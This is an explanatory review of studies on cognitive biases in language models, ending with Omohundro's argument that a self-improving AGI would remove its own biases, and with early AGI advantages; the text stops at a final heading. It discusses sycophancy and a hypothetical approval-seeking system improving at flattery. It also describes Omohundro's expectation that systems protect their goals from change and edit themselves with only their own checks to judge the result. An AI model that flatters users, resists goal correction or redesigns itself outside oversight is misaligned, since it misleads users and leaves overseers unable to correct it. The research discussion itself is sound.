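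Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found this mistake in most of the models they tested but not in people. They compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 with a representative American sample of 285 people, then with two further groups of 474 and 491. Both people and models also showed omission bias, a preference for inaction over action, but it was stronger in the models.

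Giving different advice when the same question is phrased the opposite way is stronger evidence of bad reasoning than preferring inaction. The change in advice is an error by any standard, whereas a preference for inaction could be a moral position, since many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

*New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Cheung and colleagues also looked for the source of these biases by comparing a Llama 3.1 model that had only been pretrained with the version its developer had trained as a chatbot. The chatbot had both biases and the pretrained model had neither. Post-training had apparently produced an exaggerated form of a human bias and another bias that people do not have. This is only one family of models, but it counts against the idea that every human-looking bias in a model comes from human text.

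Later work showed that a tendency to say "no" can have several causes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tended to answer "no" whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated three things that a yes/no question mixes together: the word, its place in the list of options, and the verdict it expresses. It tested ten newer models on 20 dilemmas in 1.35 million trials, varying the wording, order and labels independently.

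With extended reasoning off, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of 0.91 towards "no", out of a maximum of 1. The word itself accounted for 0.70 of this, and a preference for the option printed last accounted for 0.21. When the options were just A and B, the model had no detectable preference for rejecting a proposal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, also with reasoning off, looked almost unbiased when Huang only reversed the question. But it had a pull of 0.42 towards approving the proposal once Huang balanced the word, order and label. Every model had at least one such bias in every setting, and the newest were not consistently better. Test designers have begun to treat such errors as a separate class. *CogBias* (2026), for example, has a category for biases that arise from how developers train models.

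### Better beliefs, more human preferences

Economists distinguish errors of belief, such as misjudging a probability, from inconsistent preferences. When people are given $1,000 and offered either another $500 for certain or a coin toss for another $1,000, most take the $500. When they are given $2,000 and must either lose $500 for certain or toss a coin to lose $1,000 or nothing, most toss the coin. These preferences are inconsistent because both choices are between ending up with $1,500 for certain and having an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

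Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked twelve models six questions about preferences and ten about beliefs, 100 times each. Larger and newer models gave more rational answers about beliefs but more human-like answers about preferences. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten belief questions correctly, while the smaller of its two successors answered five correctly and the larger answered all ten. Claude 2 made the typical human choice on one of the six preference questions, and the larger and newer Claude 3 Opus did so on four.

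This roughly fits the expectation that errors weaken where the training text records outcomes but not where it records only opinions. Bini and colleagues similarly suggest that more data and computing power explain the results for beliefs, but they suspect that training on human feedback made the models' preferences more human. Their experiment cannot separate these causes.

The test questions were well known and kept their original wording, so some of the correct answers may have been memorised. But the same pattern appeared in a forecasting task with number series, where a memorised answer would have been little use. The smaller models, like people, predicted that a high or low value would persist longer than it would, and the larger models' predictions were more accurate.

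All twelve models date from 2024 or earlier, but a newer one, GPT-5, also did well on a question of belief. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites a finding by Imannezhad and colleagues that GPT-5 made the error in the Linda problem in 18.8 percent of its judgements, compared with 58.5 percent for people.

### Familiar puzzles in disguise

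If models have memorised the classic puzzles, disguising them should bring the errors back. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested this on eight pairs of models, with one model in each pair using step-by-step reasoning and the other not. The models averaged 96 percent on 50 ordinary probability exercises from a university textbook but only 59 percent on 20 counterintuitive ones. The best, ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking, reached 84 percent on the counterintuitive set. Most models were nearly perfect on classic paradoxes, but their performance fell by over 20 percent on average when the same problems were disguised. Some of the stronger models recognised the disguised problems, so the effect of familiarity may be larger than this drop suggests.

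One of the puzzles shows how recognising a problem can cause an error. In the well-known Monty Hall problem, a contestant who hopes to win a car picks one of three doors. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't hide it and offers a swap. Swapping wins the car two times in three. In the altered version, the two doors without the car hide sheep, and the contestant wants one particular sheep, whose rich owner would pay a great deal to have it back. The host cannot tell the sheep apart. After the contestant picks a door, he opens one of the other doors with a sheep behind it, choosing at random if there are two, and reveals the ordinary sheep.

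In six such games, the contestant would on average pick the valuable sheep, the ordinary sheep and the car twice each. The host must show the ordinary sheep in the two games where the contestant picked the valuable one, and would show it in one of the two where the contestant picked the car. The host can't show it in the two games where the contestant picked it. So the contestant already has the valuable sheep in two of the three games where the host shows the ordinary one. The right answer is to stay, but several models said "switch".

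People who have never heard of Monty Hall usually make a different mistake and think that switching makes no difference. Text prediction encourages the model's mistake. In the training text, a story about three doors and a game-show host nearly always leads to advice to switch, and a model can follow that pattern even when a changed detail reverses the answer. GPT-3's reply to the garbled bat-and-ball problem was probably a mistake of the same type. People also sometimes answer from a half-remembered puzzle, but they have read far fewer puzzles than a language model has.

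Avena and colleagues also added a wrong suggestion to each problem. A wrong number reduced performance by 11 percent, and a wrong number with an invented justification reduced it by 7 percent. When the justification was a mistaken answer that another model had written, performance fell by 34 percent. Every model was affected. Sycophancy, or deference to users, may explain part of the drop, but the difference between 7 and 34 percent suggests that plausible arguments caused much of it. The researchers did not test people, so the results do not show whether people would have resisted such arguments better.

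### Does a user's bias spread to the model?

Most of these experiments ask a model a single question with no prior conversation. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) instead starts with a message from a simulated user. The message is either neutral or drawn from a bank of 24,300 messages that each show one of nine biases, such as anchoring or the planning fallacy (expecting a task to take less time than it will). The study then measures all nine biases in the model's decisions. Its test scenarios come from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025), which has 30,000 tests covering 30 biases.

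A biased message increased the model's bias in six of the eight models, but only slightly. The models' average bias scores without any message were between 0.34 and 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the increases ranged from 0.02 to 0.05. Much of the effect came from having any earlier message, biased or not. For the small model Llama 3.1-8B, a neutral message raised the score from 0.35 to 0.44, while a biased one raised it only to 0.40. A message that showed a particular bias, such as anchoring, did not increase that bias more than it increased others. The planning fallacy was the only bias that consistently rose in all eight models.

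These models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are old by late-2026 standards. The score also measures the size of a shift but ignores its direction, which matters for newer models. A model that reacts to framing in the opposite way to people counts as just as biased as one that reacts like them.

### Anchoring stays, framing reverses

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) used 30 scenarios from the same set of tests but recorded the direction of each shift. A score of +1 means the largest possible shift in the direction people show, and −1 means the largest possible shift in the opposite direction. The paper tested seven models from four developers, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

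Anchoring was the only one of the six biases that went in the same direction as in people, with an average score of +0.16, and all seven models showed it. Longer reasoning did not reliably weaken it. The framing effect, in which people choose differently when the same outcomes are presented as gains or as losses, was reversed, at −0.34. A model unaffected by framing would score zero, so these models were still reacting to the wording. Kraishan suggests that training models to give rational-sounding answers may have overcorrected, though the experiment did not test this.

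Every model also leaned away from the human direction on loss aversion, escalation of commitment (putting more into a failing course of action) and confirmation bias. With only five scenarios for each bias, these three results could be specific to those scenarios. Malberg and colleagues had found mostly human-like biases in 20 models using tests from the same set. Kraishan tested newer models but used fewer scenarios and different scoring, so it is unclear how much the models themselves had changed.

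### When a model has to find the evidence

A model that passes a questionnaire might still make the same error while carrying out a task. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave ten models a search tool and questions about invented people and events, such as who directed a fictional symposium. Some documents supported the right name and others supported a wrong one. The models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, all released in 2026.

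The researchers treated the effect of search-result order as a form of anchoring. Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong name 26 percentage points more often when a document supporting it came first, and GPT-5.6 Sol 45.5 points more often. The effect was clear in nine of the ten models. When the researchers instead supplied all the relevant documents in full, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten, so a questionnaire would have missed almost all of the problem.

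The comparison is not quite even. The searching models could make only three tool calls, enough for one search and two documents, so they often had to answer with less evidence. In the 58 trials where the wrong document came first but Opus 5 had also opened one supporting the right name, it never gave the wrong name. All its errors came from trials where it had not opened a supporting document. MiniMax M2.5 gave the wrong name in two-thirds of trials even after opening a document that supported the right one. The same bias in the final answer can therefore come from poor searching in one system and poor weighing of evidence in another.

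Xiao and Yu also tested for something like the sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with a project because of what one has already put into it. They gave each model either a record of ten fruitless searches or a record of ten neutral searches of about the same length. Eight of nine models were less likely to change course after the fruitless searches. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next switched to a productive line of search in 87 percent of trials after the neutral record but only 23.5 percent after the fruitless one. For the other seven, the difference was between 4 and 17 percentage points. One classic explanation of the human effect is that people feel responsible for a losing choice, but describing the searches as the model's own rather than a previous assistant's made no detectable difference. The models' behaviour resembles the human effect, but it may simply come from a tendency to continue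 the pattern already in the text.

In a third test, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the model to check it. Accuracy fell by more than 40 percentage points for both GPT-5.6 models, largely because they found less of the opposing evidence. Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no detectable loss, so a capable language model evidently need not have at least this form of confirmation bias. However, the test could not separate the bias from trust in the user, and a search that includes the suggested name naturally returns documents that mention it.

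### What do the tests measure?

Small changes in presentation can affect a model's answer as much as the bias under study does. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to whether the options were labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that some earlier findings about the moral views of language models no longer held.

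Models may still have stable judgements that can be measured. Huang also let the models state their decisions in free text and had a second model record which side they had taken. Two different recording models agreed in 99.3 percent of cases, and the decisions fairly closely matched the ratings that the tested models gave on numerical scales. Much of the yes-no bias therefore lies in how a model turns a judgement into a one-word answer. This is still a fault in a system that has to approve or reject things, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the reasoning behind the answer is biased.

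Experiments on the same bias can also give conflicting results. According to Jhang's review, Takenami and colleagues found less anchoring in reasoning models during price negotiations, while Lou and Sun found that it persisted in stronger GPT models. Results should depend on how much relevant information a model can recall, since a model that can recall an item's price should be less influenced by someone else's figure. Tests built on easily recalled facts will therefore tend to understate the bias.

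Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that a lower score does not necessarily mean better decisions. Some biases are useful shortcuts in the right setting, and removing one requires deciding what should replace it. This objection is strongest for preferences and moral choices. It is weak for the sheep puzzle and the invented symposium, where the answer is either right or wrong.

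Several of the 2026 experiments had no human participants, so they can show that a model errs in the same direction as people, but not whether it errs more or less than a person would on the same task.

### Human, unbiased or different?

Sorted by bias, the results point to different starting points:

| Bias or error | What the experiments found | Closest starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Bat-and-ball puzzles | Almost gone by GPT-4 | No bias, at least on familiar types |
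| Linda problem | Much rarer in GPT-5 than in people | Close to no bias |
| Anchoring | Present in all seven models in one 2026 test, but earlier results conflict | Human |
| Omission bias | Stronger than in people, in models from 2024 | Human, exaggerated |
| Persisting with a dead end | Present in eight of nine models, whoever did the earlier work | Human in effect, perhaps not in cause |
| Confirmation bias | Large in some leading models, undetected in others | Depends on the model |
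| Framing | Human in GPT-3, reversed in newer models | Different |
| Pull of a word, label or position | Common, even in new models | Different |
| Following a famous puzzle's answer | Several models in 2026 | Different |

Overconfidence is missing because these experiments hardly tested it. Bini and colleagues asked only two questions about it, and a long record of forecasts is a much better test.

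An AGI developed from these models would probably start with a mixture of all three. Errors have faded most on problems that have a checkable answer and many examples in the training text. Anchoring and persistence with dead ends have faded less and are harder to spot in any single answer. Errors peculiar to language models have not clearly faded.

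## Can biases be removed by developers, or by the system itself?

Developers can already weaken some biases in language models, but no known method works on all of them, and a method that reduces one bias may make another worse. An AGI might be able to remove the remaining biases itself. How hard that would be depends partly on which stage of the system's development each bias came from.

### Where biases enter a language model

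*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey, traces cognitive biases in language models to three sources. The training text contains human errors, the architecture can favour some answers over others, and post-training can teach a model to please biased human raters.

The least obvious source of bias is the model's architecture. Most language models process each word using only the words before it. In a list of five options, the model processes the first without information from the other four, and the fifth with information from all the others. This difference does not depend on the training text, so a model could favour certain positions even if every author it learned from had been perfectly rational.

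Whether a bias comes from pretraining or post-training matters to developers because repeating pretraining is far more expensive. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the two by swapping training data between models. They used two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which their developers had fine-tuned (trained further on example instructions and answers) with different datasets. After this fine-tuning, the models differed sharply on some biases. In the table, as in Kraishan's tests, positive scores are in the human direction and negative scores are reversed. The certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes, and belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable.

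| | OLMo, pretrained | OLMo, fine-tuned | T5, pretrained | T5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained model on its own dataset and on the other model's. They repeated each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds, because chance details such as the order of the examples can affect the result. They scored every model on 32 biases. Models that shared a dataset should have had similar scores if biases came from the fine-tuning data, while models that shared a pretrained model should have had similar scores if biases came from pretraining.

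The fine-tuned models had more similar biases when they shared a pretrained model than when they shared fine-tuning data. On a measure of how distinct groups are, which runs from −1 to 1, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data and 0.014 for random grouping. For the certainty effect and for belief bias with valid arguments, most models based on OLMo had negative scores and most based on T5 had positive scores, whichever dataset they were fine-tuned on. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned also grouped by pretrained model.

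Pretraining evidently mattered more than the fine-tuning data in this experiment, but a score of 0.104 still means the groups overlapped a great deal. The table also shows that the pretrained models had hardly any bias before fine-tuning. Itzhak and colleagues suppose that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency, which fine-tuning brings out. That would also fit Cheung and colleagues' finding that a Llama chatbot had an omission bias its pretrained version lacked. But a pretrained model may also score near zero because it follows the questions poorly.

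The swap could not separate the effects of training text and architecture, since OLMo and T5 differ in both. The researchers also used only fine-tuning on examples, and at a modest scale, cutting one dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000. Developers now use much heavier post-training, including training on human ratings, and the experiment provides little evidence about how far that can change a bias.

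### How ratings teach a model to agree

Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false or unwise. In the usual method of training on ratings, people choose the better of two answers. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by scoring each answer, and further training makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when this training makes sycophancy worse. In the idealised case,

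new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward),

where β is the strength of the training. Agreement with false beliefs increases if, among the answers the model already gives, those that agree tend to have larger values of e^(β × reward). With weak training, this just means that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections.

Suppose a user makes a false claim, and the model at first agrees 30 percent of the time and corrects the user 70 percent of the time. When raters compare the two kinds of answer, they choose the agreeing one 73 percent of the time. In the standard statistical model of such choices, this means the agreeing answers have a reward one point higher. With β = 1, training multiplies the relative weight of the agreeing answers by about 2.7, so the model agrees 54 percent of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 76 percent of the time, which is a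 stronger bias toward agreement than the raters' 73 percent.

The effect is much smaller if the model rarely agrees with the false claim before training. At a starting rate of 1 percent, the same training with β = 2 would raise agreement only to about 7 percent. A model that is sure of its facts therefore has some protection. Sycophancy should do the most damage on questions the model is unsure about, where a correction would often be most useful.

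A developer can also cause the problem without retraining the model, by generating several answers and showing the user the one with the highest reward. In the example, if every agreeing answer outscored every correction, choosing the highest-scoring of four answers would also give the user an agreeing one 76 percent of the time.

Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward models often favoured agreement, and that the model's behaviour drifted in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep agreement with false beliefs from rising above its level before this stage of training. The penalty would not remove any earlier sycophancy, and it requires a way to recognise when an answer endorses a false belief.

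Sycophancy comes from the raters' preference, so the same training need not produce it when a proof checker or a software test supplies the reward. If a wrong answer scores well there, the checker is faulty and developers can repair it. An AGI trained mostly on such tasks might be less sycophantic about mathematics and code than about something harder to check, such as the merits of a research plan.

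### Telling a model to avoid the bias

The easiest remedy to apply is an instruction to the model. *CogBias* tested this on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B for four families of bias. Every question came in two versions, with and without the feature that triggers the bias, so that the researchers could compare each model's answers to the two.

Instructions worked best on the tendency to choose the first option. Without them, the models picked the first option about 78 percent of the time, against 37 percent expected by chance. Instructions raised the models' score for ignoring an option's position by 40.5 percentage points. They also improved accuracy by 5.9 points on questions that invite social stereotypes. But they made almost no difference to biases that depend on how information is presented, and they reduced accuracy by 4.4 points on questions that test biases of judgement,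 such as anchoring and the sunk-cost effect.

The difference is probably because some instructions are easier to carry out than others. A model can follow an instruction to ignore the order of a list directly. To keep an anchor from affecting its estimate, it would have to work out how far the anchor had already moved that estimate, and it might correct too little, too much or in the wrong direction.

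A more specific instruction might work better. Kraishan told seven models to restate every number in the question before answering. Anchoring fell in all five test scenarios, but the average drop was only 0.015, about a tenth of the original effect. Five of the seven models improved. With so few scenarios, the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

Sensible advice can also make reasoning worse. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely a stock's future returns were to fall within various ranges, with each question in a separate conversation. They then checked whether the answers were consistent. One model gave a probability of 40.00 percent to a small fall, 38.33 percent to a small rise, and 81.67 percent to a small change in either direction. The first two figures should add up to the third, but they come to 78.33 percent.

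A trader could profit from this inconsistency if each probability were the price, in cents, of a bet that pays a dollar. The trader would buy the bets on a small fall and a small rise for 78.33 cents and sell the bet on a small change for 81.67 cents. If the change is small, the trader collects a dollar on one of the first two bets and pays out a dollar on the third. If it is large, none of the bets pays out. The trader keeps 3.34 cents either way, or 1.1 cents for each dollar of stakes. Economists call a set of bets that guarantees a profit a Dutch book.

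The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar of stakes for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to almost 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Andrews and Sarkar then told GPT-OSS-120B to count how many of the past 60 daily returns fell in each range, start from those proportions, and then apply judgement. A statistics teacher would recommend roughly the same procedure, but it made the answers much less consistent. Giving the model the counts improved consistency. The model may have adjusted its starting figures differently in each conversation, so that having more room for judgement made its answers less consistent.

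### Further training

Training can change a model more thoroughly than an instruction can, if developers can measure the error they want to remove. They can measure whether a model's probabilities are consistent without knowing what will actually happen. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is consistent if and only if no Dutch book exists against it, where a Dutch book is a set of bets at the corresponding odds that guarantees a profit. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using the largest guaranteed profit as a penalty in training. A computer could generate any number of related questions, calculate the profit from the model's own answers, and train the model to reduce it to zero.

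Related kinds of training have worked. Andrews reports that Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned language models on the predictions of a program that revised probabilities correctly, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. Chandak and colleagues rewarded models for accurate forecasts of real events, and the forecasts also became more consistent, though the models weren't trained for consistency. Rewarding accuracy can evidently remove errors that developers didn't target.

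Training can also change how a model makes trade-offs. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) set target levels of risk aversion and fine-tuned an open model to match them when choosing between investments. The model's choices followed the targets closely. If developers can specify the behavior they want this precisely, they have a good chance of training a model to show it, at least on the kind of choice they train.

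There are many biases that neither developers nor the system itself can remove. Even complete consistency does not guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent. No Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees a loss) exists against this forecaster. The more consistent models in their data also tended to be more accurate, but a model trained only for consistency could get a perfect consistency score without learning anything about the stock market.

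### Changing a model's internal activity

Developers can also intervene inside the model while it is running. At each of its layers, a language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. *CogBias* recorded these for pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they recommended a mental shortcut or warned against it. For each family of biases, it used the average difference between the two sets as a "direction", and subtracted a multiple of that direction from the activations as the model answered new questions.

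This reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 percent in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Llama's scores on 25 tests of general ability fell by less than one percentage point on average. Reducing Qwen's judgement biases lowered its scores on the ability tests by 19 points, and reducing its biases about the presentation of information lowered them by 10.8 points, but the changes for stereotypes and option order lowered them by about one point or less.

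The control experiments make it doubtful that the researchers found each bias inside the model and weakened it. Subtracting a random direction also reduced bias, and the directions learned from the prompts did only 1.6 percent better. A direction learned for one family of biases worked almost as well on the others. The intervention may therefore have disturbed the model's processing in a general way that happened to make biased answers less common, which would also help explain the damage to Qwen's other abilities.

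In an early version, the researchers could tell biased from unbiased processing with over 99 percent accuracy, but they found that this was only because one set of prompts contained an extra instruction. In the improved version, both sets had the same structure but still gave opposite advice, so the directions may partly represent the advice rather than the bias. This kind of editing is still crude, and nobody has shown that they can find anchoring in a large language model and remove it without changing anything else.

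### More time to reason

Kraishan found that models that reason step by step before answering were not reliably less biased than closely related models, or the same model, answering directly. The reasoning models' average bias was 0.031 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If human biases come from hasty thinking, reasoning at length should have made the models less biased.

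Kraishan also varied the limit on each model's reasoning, from zero to 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The biases did not reliably shrink in any model as it reasoned more. This was also true of anchoring, the only one of the six biases that went in the human direction.

However, the limits did not always control how much the models reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 620 tokens when it could have used 8,192. GPT-5.1 used about 117 under every limit above zero, and the limit often had no effect on two other models. The experiment therefore covers short and medium amounts of reasoning, up to about 3,400 tokens, and cannot show what happens when a system works on a judgement for hours.

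Other evidence is more favourable to reasoning. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) found that several families of models followed basic principles of rational choice more consistently with reasoning switched on. One such principle is that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. When the small model Qwen3-4B chose between a sure sum and a gamble with known odds, it almost always chose whichever was worth more on average.

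The two results are compatible if reasoning helps mainly when there is something to calculate. The value of a gamble with known odds can be calculated, and a model that writes out the calculation is more likely to get it right. Kraishan's scenarios required management judgements, such as how much of a budget to allocate. No calculation would reveal an anchor's influence on these judgements, so a model can reason for a long time and still start from the wrong number.

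Reasoning can also make a model easier to mislead. When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3 to feel mild fear, it stopped gambling entirely, however good the odds. In one of their examples, the model works out that it should gamble, then notes that the user wants it to show fear, and declines. This is arguably obedience rather than a mistake, but the same process would let a model reason its way to any conclusion the prompt seemed to call for.

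### Do the improvements last?

Song and colleagues conclude from their survey that after developers remove a bias, it often re-emerges when the context changes. This is not inevitable, since Qiu and colleagues' models kept their improved handling of probabilities on tasks they had not trained on.

Consistency was easily lost on the stock-market questions. GPT-OSS-120B was the most consistent of the 15 models when Andrews and Sarkar asked about one stock on one day, but it became less consistent when they asked about two stocks together or several days in a row. Adding a news headline, which might have been useful, made it considerably less consistent, and irrelevant details could increase inconsistency about tenfold.

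Training a model on a general method, or rewarding it for correct answers across many subjects, seems to produce more lasting improvements than instructions or internal adjustments, which have a narrower reach. *CogBias*, for example, found directions in one model that were no use for detecting bias in the other. A developer who relied on such directions would have to find new ones for every new model. A correction that does not carry over from one generation to the next would be of little use to an AGI that keeps producing successors.

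### Omohundro's argument

So far, developers have done all the work of removing biases from AI systems. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently capable system would take over this work. In his 2008 lecture *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) considers a system that acts to achieve some goal and can change its own software. Almost any goal gives such a system a reason to improve itself, because an improvement made today will help it in everything it does afterwards. Irrationality wastes resources that the system could have spent on its goal, so it would have a reason to remove its own biases.

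Circular preferences are the standard example. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one unit of money to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers to swap the agent's A for C, then C for B, then B for A, charging one unit each time. The agent accepts every offer and ends up with A again, but three units poorer. The trader can repeat the cycle until the agent has no money left.

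The argument works without a dishonest trader. In Omohundro's version, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis keeps travelling in circles. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* similarly notes that going in circles uses up hours the agent could have spent on something it wanted, without anyone else gaining them.

Reasoning errors already put people and companies at a disadvantage, but only when a competitor has found a way to exploit them. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to look for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes every irrationality as an opportunity for self-improvement and concludes that systems will become more and more rational as they acquire resources. Sotala and Yampolskiy restate the argument but limit it to AGIs that understand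 these principles and want to act efficiently.

If the argument is right, an AGI's starting biases might not last long. The system would have an incentive to remove its errors whatever its goal was. But it might not be able to remove them, and some biases would not hinder it.

### What would the system gain?

Omohundro expected a system to remove its irrationalities only "if it is not too expensive". Suppose that finding and repairing the circular preference uses resources worth 300 units. The agent recovers them once the repair has saved it 100 trips round the circle. An agent that loses three units every hour should make the repair at once, but one that loses three units a year would take a century to break even. An agent could also keep its odd preferences and learn to refuse the trader's first offer.

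In the later essay, Omohundro describes the end point as the best behaviour possible with a system's resources. As in Lieder and Griffiths's resource rationality, such a system could still make systematic errors where avoiding them would use more resources than the benefit justified.

Circular preferences are also not the main problem in current models. Buchanan and Foster looked for them in twelve models choosing between investments, and found that the models ranked the investments with perfect or nearly perfect consistency. Reordering the options or adding an obviously inferior one did affect how strongly the models preferred one investment to another. But this changed their choices only when two investments were almost equally attractive, which is when a wrong choice matters least.

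Sycophancy is a harder case for Omohundro's argument that a system will remove whatever interferes with its own goals, because those goals may not include accurate answers. Sycophancy harms a user who wants the truth, but a system that developers reward for winning approval may lose nothing by it. If such a system aimed at approval, it would have reason to become better at flattery.

The system would also have to decide which of its habits are errors and which are part of its goals. Omohundro expects systems to protect their goals from change, because a system with different goals would no longer pursue the present ones. The system would therefore try to remove a strong preference for inaction if it regarded the preference as a mistake, but would defend it if it regarded it as a moral principle. Consistency alone can't settle such questions, because the agent with circular preferences can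 break the circle by reversing any one of the three. Arbital notes that, in a similar example with three cities, the argument doesn't determine which city to prefer.

### Noticing the error and editing it out

A system cannot deliberately correct an error it has not noticed. The model that gave the inconsistent probabilities answered each question in a separate conversation, so it never saw its answers side by side. Unlike a person, a software system could put the same question to many fresh copies of itself, changing only the anchor or the wording, and compare the answers. It could also search for Dutch books automatically, without waiting to see how the predicted events turn out.

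Overconfidence is harder to discover because a system needs a record of outcomes to detect it. A system could check thousands of short-term forecasts within days, but it would learn much more slowly whether it was overconfident about projects that take years, and there might be too few of those projects for a reliable answer.

A system that finds an error must also be able to change whatever produces it. Omohundro says that a system would need a precise model of its own design before it could safely redesign itself. A language model cannot correct itself by reading through its program and rewriting a faulty rule, as it was natural to imagine an AGI doing in 2008, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that developers did not set by hand and do not fully understand. Qwen's loss of 19 points shows how much damage a clumsy change to a model can do.

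Full self-understanding may not be necessary, however. Omohundro points out that a system unable to change its own code could build another agent to do the work, or add a new layer on top of the old one. A language model could likewise pass its probabilities to an ordinary program that makes them consistent, as a person with poor mental arithmetic uses a calculator. The original bias would remain, but it would no longer affect the final answer. The model could also train a successor by the methods that human developers use now.

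### Judging the repair with the same faulty reasoning

The most serious difficulty is that the system must judge its own repairs. Suppose it considers 100 possible changes to itself, 20 helpful and 80 harmful, and judges 80 percent of each kind correctly. It will approve 16 helpful changes and 16 harmful ones, so half the changes it makes will be harmful.

Now suppose the system is overconfident and believes its test is right 95 percent of the time. It would expect to approve 19 helpful changes and only four harmful ones, and would see little reason to test further. A well-calibrated system would know that an approved change had only an even chance of being helpful, and would run more tests before adopting it. Overconfidence would therefore reduce the testing that should have exposed it. Confirmation bias could have the same effect if the system mainly looked for evidence that its favourite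 change had worked.

A flawed reasoner can still improve if an external test, rather than its own judgement, determines which changes it keeps. Evolution and markets remove some errors without reasoning. An overconfident AGI could become better calibrated by committing itself to a scoring rule and keeping only the changes that improved its forecasts of events it had not yet seen. But its biases could interfere with choosing a fair test and accepting the result. Human developers could supply the test instead, for as long as they could keep up with the changes.

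## Which advantages could the first AGI systems have from the start?

An AGI could have every human bias and still outperform people, because many of its possible advantages don't depend on sound reasoning. An overconfident engineer who never slept and worked ten times as fast as their colleagues would still finish more designs, even if more of those designs needed redoing. Sotala's 2012 survey lists freedom from human errors as only one of four kinds of advantage, alongside those from hardware, self-improvement and cooperation.

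An AGI that people design and train will have some advantages only if its designers provide them. This is a third condition, in addition to Sotala's two, which are fast hardware and minds that are easy to modify.

### What comes with running on a computer

Speed is the simplest advantage. A program can be moved to faster chips, while people can't replace their neurons with faster ones. Sotala points out that a mind only 10 percent faster than a person would gain more than an extra month of thinking every year.

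Developers could also copy the first AGI systems from the start, because these systems would run on computers. A person needs two or three decades of upbringing and education before doing productive work, but a copy of a digital mind can be ready to work as soon as there is a machine to run it on. Developers already run many copies of the same language model at once, and each copy starts with everything the model learned in training.

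An AGI might never get tired or bored, since its designers don't need to build in either. Brain emulations would tire as people do, but Sotala describes saving a copy of the emulation while it is rested and going back to that copy whenever the running one tires. Language models don't need rest, though they may not use the extra hours well. Most of the models that Xiao and Yu tested were less likely to change course after a series of fruitless searches. People sometimes abandon a hopeless plan because they are sick of it, but a tireless system that tends to stay on course could continue for a very long time.

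More hardware also lets a system do more things at once, but how much time this saves depends on the task. If a fraction *f* of the work can be split among *n* processors, Amdahl's law gives the increase in speed as

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

If 95 percent of a research project can be split among copies of an AGI, 10,000 copies would finish the project only about 20 times as fast as one, because the other 5 percent would take just as long. Sotala adds that extra processors can still be useful when they don't save time, since they allow a larger problem to be solved in more detail.

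### Ten thousand agents on one problem

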